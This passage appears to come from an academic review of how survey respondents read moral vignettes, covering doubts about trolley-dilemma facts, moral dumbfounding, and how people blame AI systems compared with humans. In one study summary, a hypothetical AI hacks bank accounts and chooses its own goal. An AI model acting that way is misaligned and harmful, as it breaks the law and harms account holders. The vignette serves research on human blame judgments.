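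Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) tested a web survey that could show a definition when someone took too long to answer, without waiting for them to ask. In two laboratory experiments, people answered more accurately when they could get definitions, and especially so when the survey could also show them unasked. Taking account of a respondent's age worked better than treating everyone alike.

Statistics Norway tried a more conversational questionnaire in its Labour Force Survey. If a respondent answered "don't know", the questionnaire asked what made the question difficult and offered help with that problem. Rossbach and Gravem report in *Can we use AI chatbots to assist respondents with question clarification* that the agency abandoned the project partly because staff had to script questions and answers for every conceivable difficulty. They propose that a chatbot based on a large language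 model might now do this work.

The pilot study *Can intelligent agents improve data quality in online questionnaires?* comes close to testing that proposal. It gave some participants a chatbot to consult while they filled in an online questionnaire. Most used it, most users found it helpful, and their data were modestly better than a control group's. However, the study assessed data quality by how answers to deliberately difficult questions related to answers on established measures, so unlike the floor-lamp experiments, it did not count misreadings directly.

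Many AI interviewers are instead meant to get more information out of respondents. The chatbots in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, an experiment with 1,800 participants, asked people to elaborate on their answers and sorted the answers into categories. The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* uses a language model to ask extra questions about people's jobs so that the UK agency can classify them correctly. In an early test, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), the AI interviewer mostly failed to follow up on surprising or unclear answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that these interviewers have re-prompted people intelligently after ambiguous answers. But following up on ambiguous answers would not catch many of the misreadings described above, since someone thinking of a floor lamp can answer the furniture question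 with a clear yes.

### Questions without an answer key

If identical wording doesn't ensure that people agree on what counts as furniture, it is unlikely to make them picture the same bank customer. They probably won't notice the difference either. Conrad and Schober point out that survey respondents have little reason to doubt their own interpretation. They can reasonably assume that the researcher chose words they would understand, and a misunderstanding has no consequences for them. In one experiment, participants worked from floor plans and could click for definitions of terms like "bedroom". Those looking something up for themselves, such as the rent on a home, clicked in 48% of awkward cases, compared with only 23% for those answering a survey question.

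The accuracy figures measure how much respondents' readings differed from the official definition, not how much they differed from one another. If everyone thought that floor lamps were furniture, they would all be wrong, but they would all have read the question the same way. The variety of mistakes about furniture in the telephone study and the variety of interpretations in the smoking study are better evidence that readers differ among themselves.

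Moral vignettes can also be unclear because they leave out facts. People with a receipt for a floor lamp knew what the character had bought but were unsure whether it counted as "furniture", which an interviewer could look up. Readers of the bank vignette understand the words but don't know whether a thief is behind the transfer, and an interviewer can't look that up unless the author has already decided. When there is no official answer, researchers have to infer how people read a vignette, for example by asking them what they pictured or by stating a fact and seeing whether their answers change.

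An explanation could also influence the opinion it is supposed to help measure. Schober and colleagues warned that defining a term such as "abortion" might bias the answers, but also that a survey may not measure what researchers intend if people understand the term differently. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, tested explanations of opinion questions with 490 people who had just completed a telephone survey, mainly about the economy. Interviewers repeated five opinion questions and five factual ones, using conversational interviewing for about half the respondents. Answers to the opinion questions changed 27.8% of the time in conversational interviews and 19.7% of the time in standardised ones. For the factual questions, the figures were 9.0% and 6.8%.

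Hubbard and colleagues conclude that explanations improve people's understanding of both kinds of question. This is less certain for opinions, because the study had no equivalent of the purchase lists to show that the new answers were better. The extra changes also came mainly from defining the answer options. When interviewers could define the options, 40% of answers changed, compared with 23% in standardised interviews. When they could define terms in the question itself, 20% changed, compared with 17% in standardised interviews, a difference that could be due to chance.

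One of the definitions said that driving while tired was "extremely risky" only if it caused an accident every time. Someone who had chosen that option might change their answer after hearing this, even if their view of tired driving stayed the same. The overall pattern remained when the researchers excluded this question, but other definitions could have had a similar effect.

Explaining a moral vignette could also change the case that the respondent is judging. Suppose Ben approves of the freeze only after an interviewer tells him that bank staff will phone the customer within the hour. His first answer was not a mistake, because nothing in the original text ruled out a delay until Monday.

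## Whether respondents accept the stated facts of a moral dilemma

Stating in the bank vignette that the freeze lasts an hour could stop Ben from picturing one that lasts until Monday, but only if he believed the sentence or at least judged the case as if he did. To test whether readers do this, psychologists have mainly used *sacrificial dilemmas*, stories in which killing one person would save several others. These stories suit the purpose because they seem to leave readers little to fill in. One is the footbridge case. Another, usually paired with it, is the switch case, in which pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five.

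Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man off the footbridge, although the number of deaths is the same. Much of the research that tries to explain this difference assumes that readers accept those numbers.

### What readers take "will" to mean

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 sacrificial dilemmas, each setting five lives against one. For each dilemma, participants chose the morally better action and then estimated four probabilities. They estimated how likely the five were to survive and how likely the one was to die after killing the one person, and how likely the five were to die and how likely the one was to survive after refusing. The texts said these outcomes "will" happen, so a reader who took them literally would have answered 100% every time.

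Participants gave the five a 100% chance of being saved in only 13.6% of estimates. The average estimate was 83.6% for the switch case and 68.5% for the footbridge case. Participants more readily believed in the death they would cause, giving it a 100% chance in 37.8% of estimates. In the footbridge case, they gave the man an 86% chance of dying on average.

In Shou and colleagues' study, these estimates predicted what people chose. The odds of choosing to kill (the chance of making that choice divided by the chance of not making it) were about two and a half times as high when a participant's estimate of the chance that the five would otherwise die was one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher. They were about twice as high for the same increase in the estimated chance that killing would save the five. People were less inclined to kill if they thought the one person was more likely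 to die as a result, or more likely to survive if left alone. These links were about as strong in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge as in "impersonal" ones such as the switch.

The same doubt can matter more to one reader than to another. The more strongly participants agreed, in a separate questionnaire, that good consequences can justify acts such as torture, the more their choices depended on how likely they thought the five were to die.

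One explanation for the low estimates is that "will" expresses less certainty than researchers assume. Shou and colleagues cite work by Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková, who found that people often use the word for what they expect, as in "the battery will last for an hour and a half". A reader who understands "will" this way treats the dilemma as a forecast and decides how far to trust it.

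Another explanation is that readers understand the text but don't believe it. In the 1950s, psychologists noticed that people asked to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises often judged whether it was true instead. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, suggest that something similar happens in moral research. One of their stories involves a gangster who will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man, James, off a cliff. In their second experiment, the text said that if James is pushed, "James will die and the five people will not die". Participants gave the hostages only about a 40% chance of surviving, presumably because they saw no reason to trust the gangster. In another story, a truck driver can hit one bystander to avoid knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff, and participants gave the passengers about a 74% chance.

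These doubts change the dilemma a great deal. In both texts, killing leaves five people alive and refusing leaves one. Based on participants' average estimates, killing the bystander would leave about 3.9 people alive and refusing would leave 1.9. In the hostage story, pushing James would leave 2.1 alive and refusing would leave 2.0. An average participant would have expected pushing James to save almost no extra lives, so refusing to push him doesn't necessarily mean putting a rule against killing ahead of four extra lives. When killing and refusing were the only options, 41% of participants chose to push James and 73% chose to hit the bystander.

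The estimates may overstate how much people doubted the story when they judged it. Someone could accept the story, give a verdict, and then answer the probability question by thinking about real gangsters. In the 2020 study, many estimates were exactly 50%, which people sometimes say when they have no idea.

### Replacing "will" with "100%"

Shou and colleagues' second study avoided this difficulty by varying the wording of the dilemmas instead of asking for estimates. Its 272 participants read eight of the dilemmas. One group read that an outcome "will" happen, for example that "the five workers will survive", and the other read that there was a "100% chance" of it. The table gives the results for seven of the dilemmas, next to the average estimates from the first study, which had different participants.

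| Dilemma | Estimated chance that killing saves the five (first study) | Chose killing when told "will" | Chose killing when told "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 83.6% | 78.3% | 82.1% |
| Floods | 78.5% | 79.0% | 89.6% |
| Miners | 76.3% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Burning | 76.2% | 52.9% | 67.2% |
| Lifeboat | 72.8% | 71.0% | 81.3% |
| Bikers | 72.3% | 70.3% | 80.6% |
| Footbridge | 68.5% | 35.5% | 43.3% |

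In each of the seven dilemmas, more people chose killing when the text said "100%". The increase was smallest in the switch case, where readers in the first study had been most confident that the plan would work. In the other six, the size of the increase was not closely related to how confident those readers had been.

Shou and colleagues report that the numerical wording multiplied the odds of choosing to kill by 4.3. The percentages in the table give smaller *odds ratios* (the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other), between 1.3 and 2.3. Part of the gap arises because the 4.3 comes from a statistical model that gives each participant their own baseline. The model estimates how much the wording changes one person's odds, whereas the percentages compare whole groups. Suppose a third of people would choose killing 10% of the time, a third 50% and a third 90%. If everyone's odds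 quadruple, these figures become 31%, 80% and 97%. The overall share rises from 50% to 69%, so the group's odds only slightly more than double.

The rest of the gap may come from how the researchers coded the two wordings. The model's coefficient for wording was 0.77 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.2. The researchers say they coded "100%" as −1 and "will" as 1. Those values are two units apart, so the full difference would be 1.54, or an odds ratio of 4.7, which is close to the 4.3 they report. But "will" made people less likely to choose killing, so this coding should have produced a negative coefficient, and theirs is positive. They may have doubled 0.77 by mistake when it was already the full difference. An odds ratio of 2.2 for an individual would fit the percentages much better. Either way, the percentages, which changed by between 4 and 14 points, are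 a better guide to what a survey would find.

The experiment provides good evidence that the wording affected people's choices, but less evidence about why. Numbers may have made the outcome seem more certain or encouraged people to think arithmetically, as Shou and colleagues acknowledge. They did not ask the second group of participants for estimates, so we don't know how many believed the "100%", though some probably did not. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, report seven studies with 968 participants in which intuitions about what an action would lead to overrode the outcome the text explicitly stated.

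It is also unclear how readers deal with the uncertainty. In an earlier experiment by Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore, people were less willing to sacrifice one person when the text said the outcomes "might" happen than when it said they "will". *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, lists three possible reasons: people may discount a benefit they might not get, fall back on rules when they are unsure, or worry more about losses. Two people could therefore assume the same 70% chance of success and still disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to follow the rules, which looks like a difference in values.

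### Realistic expectations and plausible actions

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) gave the name *unconscious realism* to people's tendency to unconsciously replace a dilemma's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones. They were investigating why people object more to pushing the man off the footbridge by hand than to dropping him through a trap door with a switch. One possible explanation was that readers thought pushing was less likely to work.

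The researchers tried hard to prevent this in their version of the footbridge story. They specified that the man and his heavy backpack together weigh enough to stop the trolley, that the bystander is too light to stop it by jumping himself, and that there is no time to take the backpack off. They also told participants that the story might be unrealistic and asked them to suspend disbelief. They excluded the 31 of 664 participants who said they couldn't or wouldn't do so.

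After giving their verdicts, the remaining participants estimated how likely the action was to really turn out as described, better, or worse. Those who thought a worse result more likely also found the action less acceptable, even though they had not reported any trouble suspending disbelief. So asking people whether they accept a story's facts may miss some people whose doubts are related to their answers. Greene and colleagues cautioned that participants might have formed their expectations afterwards to justify their verdicts, and that a correlation can't show which caused the other. Participants also still found pushing less acceptable than using the switch after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

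During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could use a sacrificial dilemma that respondents had seen in the news. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022) asked people in France to imagine running a hospital department that has run out of oxygen. Five new patients will die unless the respondent takes the oxygen tank from another patient, who is in critical condition and will die without it. In the first experiment, half of the 140 participants read this story and half read about an antibiotic shortage after a bacterium contaminated a city's water. Participants found the Covid-19 story more realistic, but verdicts on the two stories were similar.

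The second experiment, with 320 students, varied how plausible it was that the action would work. In the more plausible versions, students read that the action guaranteed "a 100% probability" of saving the five and that there was no alternative, because the patients would not survive a transfer and oxygen from another hospital would arrive too late. On a scale from 1 to 6, students' belief that the action would save the five averaged 4.9 with these additions and 3.6 without them. Their belief that there was no better alternative averaged 2.2 without the additions and 3.1 with them, which is still slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

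The additions made students more willing to take the oxygen, but did not change how appropriate they thought it was. This difference between willingness and appropriateness may not be general, because Carron and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Anita Körner and colleagues in which plausibility did affect how appropriate people found the killing. Carron and colleagues suggest that people may judge an act mainly by moral rules but decide what to do mainly by the likely outcome. If that is right, stating the facts more firmly could affect answers to "Did the assistant do the right thing?" less than answers to "Should the bank switch this feature on?"

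Some texts also fail to state an outcome. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment that compared a conventional trolley story with one that stated every consequence of each option. The odds of choosing to sacrifice one person for five were nearly 20 times as high with the full version. Even if this odds ratio exaggerates the change in percentages, as Shou and colleagues' does, the effect was probably large. Researchers should check that the text states the relevant fact before they attribute an unexpected answer to disbelief.

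### A harmless act that readers thought was harmful

Readers doubt the good outcomes in trolley stories, and they also doubt that the incest in a well-known story by Jonathan Haidt will do no harm. In that story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards. Eyal and colleagues later used the story in their study of psychological distance. Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy interviewed people about it in 2000. When someone objected to what the siblings did, the interviewer argued back, mainly by pointing out that nobody had been harmed. Only 20% of participants approved at first, and 32% approved by the end. Many of the others gave up one reason after another and said that they just knew it was wrong.

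Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". Haidt took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings, such as disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards. But if participants thought Julie and Mark would come to harm, they had an ordinary reason to disapprove.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students how believable they found the story, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the couple would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that the couple would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

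Royzman and colleagues then interviewed another 28 students, using an approach modelled on Haidt's. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm "has occurred or will occur". Fifteen seemed dumbfounded, choosing at some point a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said afterwards that they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, who all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to do so or thought they were required to answer as if no harm would follow.

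The interviewer had changed what these students were willing to say but not what they believed. This is a problem for researchers who check a vignette by asking people whether they accept its facts. A cooperative respondent may say yes because accepting them seems to be a condition of taking part.

In their third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues took account of beliefs about harm and the standards by which people judge right and wrong, and estimated the rate of true dumbfounding at about zero. This estimate depends on treating a reason that someone endorses as the reason for their verdict, but people may endorse reasons that played no part in it. Believing in harm wasn't enough to make people disapprove. Of the seven students in the interviews who did not object to what Julie and Mark did, five also doubted that there would be no bad consequences. Those who disapproved and those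 who did not differed more over the relationship, which six of the seven believed would be unharmed, compared with two of the 21 who disapproved.

The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite another finding in Haidt's favour. When Haidt and Bjorklund gave people a distracting task during the interview, more of them became dumbfounded, but their judgements stayed the same. The notes add that Cillian McHugh and colleagues found further evidence for this effect in 2023. It suggests that stating reasons takes more effort than reaching a verdict. But distraction could make it harder to state an existing reason as well as to invent one, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute. It also doesn't answer Royzman and colleagues' simpler point that most readers were judging an act they thought was harmful, even though the story was written to describe a harmless one.

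### Whether beliefs shape verdicts or verdicts shape beliefs

Someone might refuse to push the man off the footbridge because they think it probably wouldn't stop the trolley. Or they might be horrified at the idea of pushing him and so conclude that it wouldn't work. Either would produce the correlations that Shou, Greene and Royzman found.

Shou and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation, in which people adjust their estimates to justify a choice they have just made. They repeated four of the dilemmas with an attractive third option. In a story about toxic fumes in a hospital, for example, participants could seal the ventilation system so that the fumes reached nobody. Anyone who picked this option did not have to justify either killing or refusing to kill. Control versions had a third option that nobody would want. Participants' estimates for the original two options did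 not differ significantly between the versions.

These participants had already given estimates for the same dilemmas and may have remembered them. Shou and Song's second experiment avoided this problem by giving different versions to different people, 401 in all. Some made their choice first, some estimated the probabilities first, and some had a third option in which nobody died. The estimates were again similar.

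So people probably didn't make up their estimates just to defend an answer. But these checks can't rule out a moral reaction that affects both the answer and the estimate. A reader horrified at the idea of pushing a man to his death will feel that way whether or not there is a third option, and whichever question comes first. To test for this, researchers have to change people's moral views and see whether their factual beliefs change too.

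*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes an experiment on whether people accept the stated facts of a moral dilemma. Liu and Ditto had surveyed more than 1,500 people about issues such as capital punishment and harsh interrogation. People who thought a policy was wrong whatever its effects also tended to believe that it had high costs and few benefits. Similarly, in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley, people who found pushing inherently immoral thought it was less likely to stop the trolley and that the man would suffer more.

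Liu and Ditto then had people read an essay arguing that the death penalty was inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned its costs or benefits. Readers' moral views moved towards the essay they had read, and so did their factual beliefs. Those who read that the death penalty was immoral became more inclined to think that it kills innocent people and less inclined to think that it prevents crime. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a desire for coherence, which leads people to believe that the right act also has the best results. Some readers may instead have guessed at facts that the essay's author would have agreed with.

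Values can also affect what people think they see. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 200 Americans a video of police breaking up a demonstration. They told half the viewers that the demonstrators were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were opposing the military's ban on openly gay soldiers outside a college recruitment office. Viewers with different cultural values disagreed about whether the demonstrators had blocked or threatened people, and which viewers saw a peaceful protest depended on the supposed cause. Since everyone watched the same video and the researchers assigned the cause at random, the difference between the two groups must have come from how viewers responded to the cause. The video left viewers to interpret ambiguous behaviour, so the experiment is closer to a vignette that omits a fact than to one that states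 it.

*Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, argues that liberals and conservatives both condemn what they see as harmful, but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to harm. Its eight studies measured these *assumptions of vulnerability* for groups that included the powerful and "the Othered", as well as for the environment and the divine. Liberals tended to see some groups as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more alike in vulnerability. These assumptions helped to explain political disagreement about issues such as immigration and policing, and changing them in an experiment also changed people's moral judgements. All the participants were in the United States, and most of the samples were not nationally representative.

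An assumption of vulnerability may not be purely a belief about the world. Someone who rates police officers as highly vulnerable may be thinking of injury statistics or expressing loyalty to the police. If the rating partly expresses loyalty, treating it as a construal leads to the same mistake that the variance formula can cause.

These experiments suggest that people's verdicts shift when the stated probability changes, and that their beliefs about the facts shift when their moral views change. No study here measures both effects in the same people reading the same vignette, so the evidence doesn't show which is stronger.

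### Disagreement that remains

Even when the text put the chance of success at 100%, 57% of Shou and colleagues' participants thought it was better not to push the man off the footbridge, and 18% thought it was better not to pull the lever. The researchers suggest that some people have *protected values*, which they will not trade for a better outcome. Some of the 57% may still have doubted that the plan would work, so the disagreement may not be entirely about values.

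Stating the outcome more firmly can increase or decrease agreement. In the dilemma called Burning, it turned a nearly even split into a two-thirds majority for killing. In the footbridge dilemma, it reduced the majority against pushing from 65% to 57%. Some people had apparently opposed pushing only because they doubted it would work, which made the opposition look more united than it was.

Another approach is to measure people's beliefs and adjust for them statistically. In Shou and Song's second experiment, this reduced the difference between the truck and hostage stories until it was no longer statistically significant. In Shou and colleagues' 18 dilemmas, however, the odds of choosing to kill were still about 3.5 times as high in the impersonal dilemmas as in the personal ones after adjustment. Both results concern differences between stories, but a pollster usually wants to know why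 people disagree about a single story. Carron and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to that question. Five ratings of how realistic and plausible the story was explained only about 9% of the variation in students' willingness to take the oxygen.

The other 91% doesn't measure disagreement about values. People's ratings are imprecise, so adjusting for them doesn't remove all of the effect of their beliefs. The ratings also covered only a few of the things that students might have pictured. They didn't cover, for instance, how long the patient in critical condition would otherwise have lived. But if students' values influenced their ratings, the adjustment also removed some of the disagreement about values. Stating a fact in the text avoids this last problem to the extent that readers believe the text, which is one reason to prefer it.

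None of these experiments was about an AI system. Readers may find it easier to accept that a bank's fraud alarm is right 60% of the time than that a man with a backpack can stop a trolley. But many people have settled opinions about banks or about software that makes decisions for them, which most don't have about trolleys. Someone who objects to automated decisions on principle may assume that the bank is exaggerating the 60% figure.

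## What respondents assume about the AI in a scenario

The bank vignette describes its main character only as "a bank's AI assistant". One reader may picture a simple rule that freezes every transfer above a certain sum, while another may picture a chatbot that has read the customer's messages and worked out that somebody is pressuring him. Readers may also differ over whether software can do right or wrong, or whether the question is about the bank that installed it. They would have to assume less about a human clerk in the same role, since most people know roughly what a clerk can do and who gives a clerk orders.

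### A pilot, a drone and an AI

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz gave 720 people online a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile would kill terrorists planning a suicide bombing, but it might also kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the final decision and either carries out the strike or does not. Each participant read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the pilot or machine deserved, and explained both answers.

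Many participants rejected the question in their explanations, writing that the machine had no moral compass or was "merely programmed". The researchers searched for such phrases with software and checked some of the results by hand. By their count, 29% of the people who read about the AI denied that it could be a moral agent, compared with 51% of those who read about the drone. The AI and the drone faced the same decision, so the gap must come largely from what people took each to be. Perhaps "drone" suggests an aircraft that somebody else is flying.

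Malle and colleagues excluded everyone who had rejected the question, which left about 500 people. Of these, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel the strike and 15% thought the pilot was wrong to launch it. For the two machines, the figures were 20% for cancelling and 28% for launching. Participants also blamed the pilot somewhat more than the machines for cancelling, and somewhat less for launching.

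This was not because people wanted machines to act differently. In two further studies, with about 550 participants each, the researchers asked what the pilot or machine should do before revealing what it did. Support for launching was almost the same for the AI (83%), the drone (80%) and the pilot (83%). The researchers' explanation is that people picture a pilot as part of a chain of command, so a pilot who launches is carrying out an approved plan and one who cancels is defying it. People see a machine as more independent, so the commanders' approval does less to excuse a launch or condemn a cancellation.

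They tested this by changing how independent the drone and the pilot seemed. When they deleted the word "autonomous" from every mention of the drone except the first, the difference in blame between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer statistically significant. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide, the pilot's extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although this change narrowly missed significance. The evidence is tentative, because the original difference was small and a separate sample could have produced a smaller one by chance. If the result holds up, a single adjective can determine whether a survey finds that the public judges machines and people by different standards.

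### Leaving out people who reject the question

Studies often exclude participants who don't accept the story, but they usually exclude a smaller share than the drone study did. Greene and colleagues' footbridge study excluded only about 5% of its participants for this reason. Any claim based on the drone study about how "people" blame an autonomous drone describes fewer than half of those who were asked.

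Malle and colleagues defend the exclusion by noting that most of the people they left out gave the machine little or no blame. Including them, they argue, would lower the machines' average blame but would not affect the comparison between launching and cancelling. That is true only if the machine gets equal blame for both decisions, since a difference of zero stays at zero. Suppose instead that people who accept the drone as a moral agent give it 50 points of blame for cancelling and 30 for launching, a difference of 20. If an equal number of people give it 0 either way, the averages fall to 25 and 15 and the difference halves. The researchers describe blame in their first study as roughly equal, but it may differ between the two decisions in other studies.

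The exclusion also applied only to people who read about a machine. Nobody who read about the pilot could object that the pilot was merely programmed, so that group kept everyone who would have raised this objection to a drone. Random assignment had made the groups alike, and the exclusion may have undone this. For example, if people who dismiss the idea of a moral machine also tend to respect military orders, some of the difference in responses to the pilot and the machine comes from who remained in each group.

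The excluded answers may be among the most informative for value elicitation. "It's a machine" can express a belief about drones, that they are tools and the blame belongs to whoever sent them. It can also express a moral objection to letting machines make such decisions. In Chen and Xie's survey about a repair robot, reported in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), one participant made this objection, writing that "Robots should not be making judgement calls on who should live or die".

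That objection seems to be common. In the first of nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants rated how acceptable it was for a human driver or an autonomous computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a scale from 1 to 5, the driver averaged 4.3 and the program 2.8. Later studies found the same aversion in medical and military cases even when the text said the machine's decision had turned out well, so people were not simply assuming that machines choose badly. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, and it was weaker when the machine only gave advice.

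If a survey asks only whether the bank's assistant did the right thing, respondents who object to software freezing payments at all have no good way to say so. They may answer no because of that objection, or yes because this particular freeze was sensible.

### How much the machine decides for itself

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied an AI's independence in a story where it makes money by hacking into bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated the AI's and the user's blame from 0 to 100.

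| What the text says | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Who received more blame depended on who had chosen the hacking and hardly at all on who had chosen the goal, even though the AI in the last version was seeking power. If a vignette said only that "a man's AI hacked into bank accounts to make money for him", readers would have to guess whether he had asked for the hacking, and their guesses could reverse who they blamed more.

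People disagreed even when the scenario stated the facts. In an earlier study, Carro and Lagnado gave all 50 participants the middle version. Their ratings of the user's blame averaged 45 on a 100-point scale, with a very wide standard deviation of 35. Some may have thought the user should have foreseen the crime, and others that nobody could have, but they may also have had different standards for blame.

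What people believe about a machine's mind can affect the standard they apply. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analysed 625 people's answers to nine stories about "Alice", who was a human or one of four machines. In one story, Alice digs through a grave by accident, and in another she gives women smaller pay rises. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was. The researchers then estimated how wrongness (*W*) depended on harm (*H*) and intention (*I*), with each running from 0 to 1:

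> Human: W = 0.16 + 0.37I + 0.20H + 0.23HI
>
> Machine: W = 0.20 + 0.22I + 0.33H + 0.16HI

In these formulas, harm counts for more with machines and intention for more with humans. An act that seems harmful but mostly accidental, with *H* at 0.8 and *I* at 0.2, gets a wrongness score of 0.53 for a machine and 0.43 for a human. If the act instead seems deliberate but fairly harmless, with the two values swapped, the scores are 0.46 for the machine and 0.54 for the human.

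People judged the machine more as they judge humans when it was described as better able to plan and act, but not when it was described as better able to feel. Two readers of the bank vignette could therefore share a principle, such as "judge those who can form intentions by what they intended", and still apply it differently because one pictures the AI as a simple rule and the other pictures it as a planner.

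People sometimes attribute mental states to machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants ascribed knowledge to a robot about as readily as to a person or a group, and knowingly causing harm counted against all three in the same way. But in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), participants blamed humans more than AIs for nearly identical wrongs adapted from real incidents. They often explained that the AI was programmed and so had not acted intentionally.

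### Names for the same machine

Researchers often give participants little more than a name for the system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested how ten such names affect people's impressions of a system. Each of 397 people rated one term, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "decision support system", without learning what the system was for. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how capable and 14% in how controllable. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and less controllable than "computer program".

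The term used for the system made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with humans may lead people to take every term to mean simply "not a human".

In a second study, 622 people read vignettes from earlier research by Lee, who had found that people trusted an algorithm to assign factory maintenance work about as much as they trusted a human manager. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". When they called it "artificial intelligence", an "automated system", a "sophisticated statistical model" or an "algorithm", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. If they had tested only one term, whether they replicated Lee's result would have depended on which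 one they chose. However, Lee had also used "algorithm", so wording can't explain the whole discrepancy, and some of the terms may have reached or missed significance by chance.

Newer words have the same problem. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which people consistently preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". Respondents might be less likely to approve of the same freeze if the bank vignette said "chatbot" instead of "AI assistant".

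### The people and laws behind the machine

Chen and Xie's August 2025 survey of 1,002 US adults shows that stating even an obvious fact about an AI can change people's judgments. In the scenario, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. When a human repairman stood at the lever, 71% of participants said that diverting the train was permissible, and the figure was the same for an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". It fell to 62% when the text added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The share who said the robot *should* divert the train fell from 79% to 68%.

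People presumably know that somebody programs a robot, so mentioning the engineers can't have told them much, but it may have changed how they thought about the decision. Chen and Xie suggest that people see a programmed choice as a standing rule for all future accidents rather than a response to this one, or that mentioning the engineers reminds them that somebody chose to hand the decision to a machine. They note that participants may have applied the same principles to different facts.

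A fourth group judged the engineers instead of the robot, and 65% said the engineers should program it to divert the train. A company writing rules for its AI could therefore get different answers depending on whether it asks what the AI should do or what its engineers should make it do.

Readers may also make assumptions about the law. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Huang (2019) told 952 Americans about a driverless car controlled by an AI called Charlie. Charlie swerves to avoid a falling tree and must then either hit two cyclists or crash into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger. It chooses the ditch. Each participant read one of three statements about the law before judging this choice.

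| What the law says the car must do | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put its own passengers first | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Minimise casualties | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| Nothing | 8% | 57% | 35% |

People were more likely to think the sacrifice was morally required if the law demanded it, and more likely to think it was morally prohibited if the law put passengers first. Huang could not tell whether they felt a duty to obey the law, took it as moral guidance, or used it to work out what was normal.

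If a scenario doesn't mention the law, readers may make their own assumptions about it, perhaps applying the law for human drivers. One reader of the bank vignette may assume that the bank has a legal duty to stop fraud, and another that it has no right to hold the customer's money. Telling readers that no law covers the case can also sway them, since it may suggest that society accepts any choice.

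Huang deliberately left readers to imagine how sophisticated Charlie was. Participants read that the decision was Charlie's, but only 11% named Charlie when they could name several parties who shared moral responsibility for the crash. Sixty-six percent named the company that created Charlie, 43% the lawmakers and 32% the car's owner.

More people blamed the AI in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 199 US mock jurors. The cases involved generative AI. In one, criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice. Participants first learned what "legally relevant fault" means and then divided it among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. At this stage, 36% gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and participants divided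 the fault again. They moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

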